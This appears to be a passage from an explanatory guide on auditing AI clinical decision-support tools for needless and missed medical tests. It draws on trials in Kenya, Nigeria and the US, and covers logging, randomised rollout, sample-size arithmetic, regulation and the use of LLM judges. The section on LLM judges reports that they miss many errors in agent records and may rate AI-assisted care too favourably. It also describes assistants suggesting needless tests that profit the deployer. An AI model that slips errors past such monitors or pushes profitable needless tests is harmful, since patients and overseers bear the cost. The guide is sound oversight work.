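Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool checks the record during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a warning before continuing if the signal is red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool.

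Physicians rated a random sample of visits without knowing which group each came from. They counted both needless and missing tests as errors. Errors in the choice of tests occurred in roughly 31% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, a relative reduction of 10.3% (confidence interval 1.0% to 18.8%). The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for clinician and clinic. Clinicians with the tool missed fewer key tests, but the main results don't include the total number of tests they ordered. OpenAI, whose model ran the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

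The tool's warnings also did not reliably identify bad test choices. Physicians found testing errors in 29.4% of visits that ended with a red signal about tests and in 30.7% of those that ended with a green one. (For diagnosis, the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%.) An auditor therefore can't use an assistant's own alerts to measure overuse.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later randomised trial of nearly the same tool, analysing 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The trial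 measured a few specific tests. Among patients at risk of diabetes, for example, 5.1% had a diabetes test with the tool and 5.8% without it. The trial did not report the total number of tests, so it can't show whether the tool increased testing overall.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' decisions with an AI system's advice in 461 virtual urgent care visits in the United States. The system, from K Health, combines models trained on medical records with rules from guidelines. Reviewers rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. When the two disagreed and at least one did badly, reviewers most often faulted the physicians for leaving out a test or treating without enough evidence (22.8% of these cases). They faulted the AI for needless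 emergency referrals in 8.0%.

The reviewers rated advice, and the study did not count orders. Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did. The reviewers knew which advice came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study.

The best evidence on tests comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, saw a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which had AI help. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia. It did not significantly increase detection of any of these conditions. A count of all tests could have hidden the changes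 in testing because they partly cancel out.

Academic physicians who later read some of the notes preferred the plans made with AI help, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. An audit based only on notes could therefore make an assistant look better than it is. None of these four studies compared clinics that earn more from testing with clinics that don't.

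### Logging each step

An audit needs a record of each visit that includes:

- what the clinician planned before seeing any advice
- what the assistant suggested, with conditional suggestions marked as such
- what someone ordered, and whether that was the doctor, a nurse following a protocol or the software itself
- the result, and what anyone did about it
- the version of the model and the deployer's instructions on that day

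Suppose an assistant suggests a needless blood panel in 300 of 1,000 visits, and doctors order it in 90. An audit should count both suggestions and orders, because suggestions alone would overstate the harm to these patients, while orders alone would hide the risk that a new doctor or a busier clinic might order all 300. The log should also record what each doctor planned before seeing the suggestion, since doctors would have ordered some of the 90 panels anyway.

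Clinicians vary a lot in how they filter software's advice. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests* describes a randomised trial of decision-support software in 26 departments of three German university hospitals. The software did not noticeably change the number of scans, because few physicians altered their requests. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings and ignored 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the warnings unjustified.

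Clinicians also follow bad advice. Abaluck and colleagues report in the World Bank version of their paper that health workers in Nigeria were only slightly more likely to follow suggestions that matched the physician's decision than suggestions that didn't. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions without warning them that some of the AI's answers were wrong. A deployer can't assume that a doctor's final decision will keep needless suggestions from doing harm.

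Management can weaken the filter further. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked. In the group with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% to 20%. This probably helped, since most of the warnings were sound. But ranking doctors by how often they resolve the assistant's warnings also gives them a reason to order the needless tests it suggests.

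### Giving some clinicians the assistant first

Comparing orders before and after the launch is unreliable, because a flu season or a new guideline can also change what doctors order. Randomising who gets the assistant solves this, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise providers or whole institutions. Randomising patients works less well, since a doctor who learns something from the assistant will use it on the next patient. At Penda, for example, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it.

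Clinicians in the same building can also learn from each other, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Randomising whole clinics reduces this problem but usually takes more visits. A health system that wants everyone to have the assistant can introduce it to clinics in random order and, each month, compare those that have it with those still waiting.

Penda also ran its tool in "shadow mode" for the comparison group, logging the advice without showing it to the doctor. An auditor could use the logs to find every visit in which the assistant suggested a back scan, whether or not the doctor saw the suggestion. If 30% of those patients get the scan when the doctor sees the advice and 18% when the doctor doesn't, the advice probably caused the difference. The comparison is most reliable for the first suggestion in a visit, because later suggestions depend on how the doctor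 responded to earlier ones.

### What to count

An assistant can change the number of orders counted as low-value without changing care. For example, an assistant that reminds doctors to ask about weight loss will lead them to record more red flags, so a strict claims rule will count fewer of the same back scans as low-value. By the end of the Penda study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. An auditor should therefore report all back scans per 1,000 visits alongside the low-value count, and check some of the recorded symptoms with patients.

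The share of tests that change care is useful too, but a reviewer has to judge whether the change was for the better. The share also depends on who was already getting tested. Here are invented results for 1,000 patients:

| | Tests | Patients found to have the disease | Share of tests that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Assistant A | 150 | 25 | 17% |
| Assistant B | 50 | 15 | 30% |

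Assistant A makes testing look less efficient because doctors were already testing the patients who looked sickest, so the additional tests were bound to find fewer cases per test. Those 50 additional tests found five cases, or 10%, which is far above the 1.6% testing threshold in the first section's example. Assistant B has the best yield but misses five patients whom the doctors would have found. The audit should therefore estimate the yield of the tests that the assistant added or removed. An auditor can't identify those tests from a list of orders, but a randomised comparison gives their number and yield.

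Randomising the clinicians makes care cascades easier to compare. The auditor then counts scans, specialist visits and procedures within 90 days for all patients in both groups, including those who had no test at first. If the auditor counted follow-up only for tested patients, the two groups would contain different kinds of people, because the assistant affects who gets tested.

Auditors need to search later visits, hospital records and deaths over a longer period to find missed diagnoses. A ninety-day search will find most missed heart attacks but few missed slow-growing cancers. Patient satisfaction is a poor substitute for this search. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they expected.

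### How many visits an audit needs

Let p₁ be the rate of some event without the assistant and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs this many visits:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in low-value orders from 16% to 20% of visits takes about 1,450 visits per group if visits are independent. But some doctors order far more than others, so 50 visits to one doctor provide less information than single visits to 50 doctors. The corrected sample size is the original multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of visits per doctor and ρ is the correlation between visits to the same doctor. With 50 visits per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so the audit needs about 5,000 visits from 100 doctors per group.

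Collecting more visits from each doctor helps little. With 250 visits per doctor, the audit would need about 19,400 visits per group and still involve 78 doctors. The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation between visits to the same doctor, so a clinic should estimate that correlation from its own past orders. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a sample-size multiplier of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only 0.006 for treatment failure. Test orders probably vary more from doctor to doctor.

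| Change to detect | Visits per group if independent | Visits per group with 50 per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value orders rise from 16% to 20% | 1,450 | 5,000 |
| The same rise, measured by an imperfect claims rule | 3,900 | 13,400 |
| Needed tests ordered fall from 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 3,800 |
| Missed diagnoses rise from 0.5% to 0.75% | 15,600 | 54,000 |

The second row assumes a rule with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%, the medians cited earlier for claims rules. The rule's mistakes shrink the apparent rise from 4 percentage points to 2.7. The third row includes only visits by patients who clearly need a test.

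An audit sized to detect overuse will usually miss underuse. With 5,000 visits per group, the auditor should expect about 25 missed diagnoses without the assistant and 37 or 38 with it. The chance of detecting that increase is about 35% if missed diagnoses don't cluster by doctor, and 13% if they cluster as strongly as orders do. If the auditor instead finds 25 in each group, reporting "no significant difference in missed diagnoses" would be true but falsely reassuring. Even without clustering, that result would be compatible with an increase of 0.28 percentage points, more than half the original rate.

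Several organisations could pool their visits, but even then there might be too few to measure rare outcomes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. A single clinic can more practically count needed tests that nobody ordered, since these omissions are far more common than missed diagnoses and happen before them. But someone has to read the records to identify which patients needed a test.

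### Reviewing a sample

Reviewers should judge each order on what the doctor knew at the time, without seeing the test result or knowing whether the doctor had the assistant. Any phrases that reveal the assistant's use must therefore be removed from the notes. Two physicians should review at least some of the same visits, because reviewers often disagree. In the Penda study, pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained a testing error (a score of 0.285, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

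AI judges could check every visit cheaply, and researchers already use them widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies that use AI judges, 40% of them about clinical decision support. But it is unclear whether the judges detect the errors that matter. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026), Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one known error. Six open-weight models then judged the faulty and correct versions separately.

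Judges who saw only the agent's final answer were useless when the error left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. With the full record they did much better, but unevenly:

| Error | Share the judges caught, on average |
|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% |
| Needed laboratory check skipped | 95% |
| Order placed or left out against the laboratory result | 78% |
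| Laboratory value misreported | 49% |

The errors in the third row are the closest to overuse and underuse, but they were violations of clear rules, such as replacing potassium in a patient who had enough. The judges might do worse on harder questions, such as whether a worried patient should have a back scan. Newer commercial models might do better than these six.

Ghafouri found that showing AI judges the agent's reasoning did not help them overall and made them worse at spotting misreported values, so an auditor should give an AI judge the patient's record without the assistant's explanation. Combining the judges' majority vote with a simple rule-based checker caught 97% of the errors. False alarms are still a problem when errors are rare. If one record in 100 contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

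AI judges may also favour AI-assisted care. Physicians in the Penda study found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while two OpenAI models rating the same kinds of records found 21.5% and 19.1% fewer. The models may have given AI-assisted care better ratings partly because its notes were longer. For testing errors, the models' estimated reductions of 9.9% and 13.7% were closer to the physicians' 10.3%.

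A sensible approach is to have AI judges screen every visit and physicians read the flagged visits plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judges flag 500 of 10,000 visits, and physicians find three errors in a random sample of 300 unflagged visits. That suggests about 95 errors among all 9,500 unflagged visits, which physicians would have missed by reading only the flagged ones.

Auditors can take their grading criteria from guidelines. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) turned 436 summaries of medical guidance into thousands of automatically graded cases. Their AI grader gave the same rating as physicians on 89% of 200 plans, though they had tuned it on those same cases. Its four-point scale treats ordering a test too early as a minor deviation and a clinically significant omission as a moderate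 one. This weighting may be right for safety, but an auditor would learn little about overuse from the average score alone.

The same study shows how such a score can reward doing more. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans, read an AI's advice and could then revise their plans. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mostly because the physicians added steps they had left out. Some of those additions were surely needed, since many cases came from hospital and specialist care. The auditor also has to use the current local edition of the guidelines. Models given no guideline text did 11 percentage points better on US cases than on matched international ones.

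### Test patients and the deployer's income

If the clinic's management agrees, an audit can also send in actors posing as patients, unannounced, as the studies of prescribing did. Testers can run written cases through the live product too. With either method, the test patients should include some who need a scan and some who don't.

Actors posing as patients can also present the same case while changing only their insurance. If needless tests are ordered in 10% of visits with one kind of insurance and 20% with another, detecting the difference takes about 200 independent visits with each kind. These visits show how the clinic acts on the assistant's suggestions. Written cases are cheaper to repeat but show only the suggestions themselves.

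Among real patients, raw testing rates may differ between two insurance groups because one group is sicker. The auditor should therefore estimate the assistant's effect within each group and then compare the two effects. Detecting a four-point difference between the effects takes about 5,800 visits per group before accounting for clustering, roughly four times as many as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

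Sorting the orders by what the deployer earns from them is just as important. If orders for blood panels from the clinic's own laboratory rise with the assistant while orders for similar panels from an outside laboratory don't, income is a likely reason, though convenience is another. Rerunning the same cases with neutral instructions, as in the earlier test of deployers' instructions, can help separate the two. If the deployer receives a fixed sum per patient, the auditor should look hardest for needed tests that are no longer ordered.

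### Who can demand an audit

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can insist on logs, a staggered launch and notice of every change to the model. Insurers can demand the medical records behind the claims they pay, but those records may not include what the assistant suggested.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves many assistants for clinicians unregulated. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a health professional's decision, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA loosened its interpretation of the law in January 2026, saying it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. Assistants that advise patients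 directly don't qualify for the exemption. The FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of the software it does regulate, but has no general requirement to report low-value orders.

Since January 2025, federal rules on algorithm transparency have required companies that make certified medical record systems to tell users how any predictive tools they supply were built and tested. The rules don't require anyone to count orders, and they don't cover an assistant that a doctor opens separately in a browser. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a hospital that wants the information should require it in the contract.

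Prosecutors can compel much more disclosure, but only when they suspect a crime or fraud. The Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits paying for orders that federal health programmes cover, which is what Purdue did in the Practice Fusion case. The False Claims Act lets the government demand documents and testimony before suing, and lets whistleblowers bring cases themselves. In July 2025 the justice and health departments said they would prioritise enforcement against manipulating record systems to drive inappropriate use of Medicare services.

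These laws would rarely apply to an assistant that overtests only because it learned to do so from medical records. Nobody paid to influence the orders, and liability for a false claim requires knowledge or at least reckless disregard. But a deployer that learns from an audit that it is billing Medicare for needless tests, and continues to do so, can no longer claim that it didn't know. Audit data could also matter in kickback cases, because several US appeals courts require proof that a claim would not have included the item without the kickback. A randomised launch or a shadow-mode log is one of the few ways to estimate how many orders an assistant caused.

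The European Union has broader requirements. Software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must already monitor its safety and performance after sale. For devices that need an outside body's approval, the EU's AI Act adds requirements for automatic logging, human oversight and monitoring. These additional requirements don't yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

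The Act will require deployers to keep the logs for at least six months and will let regulators ask for them, but it doesn't specifically require a count of needless tests or missed diagnoses. Six months is long enough to follow a 90-day cascade, but many missed cancers take longer to appear, so a deployer that wants to find them has to keep its logs for years.
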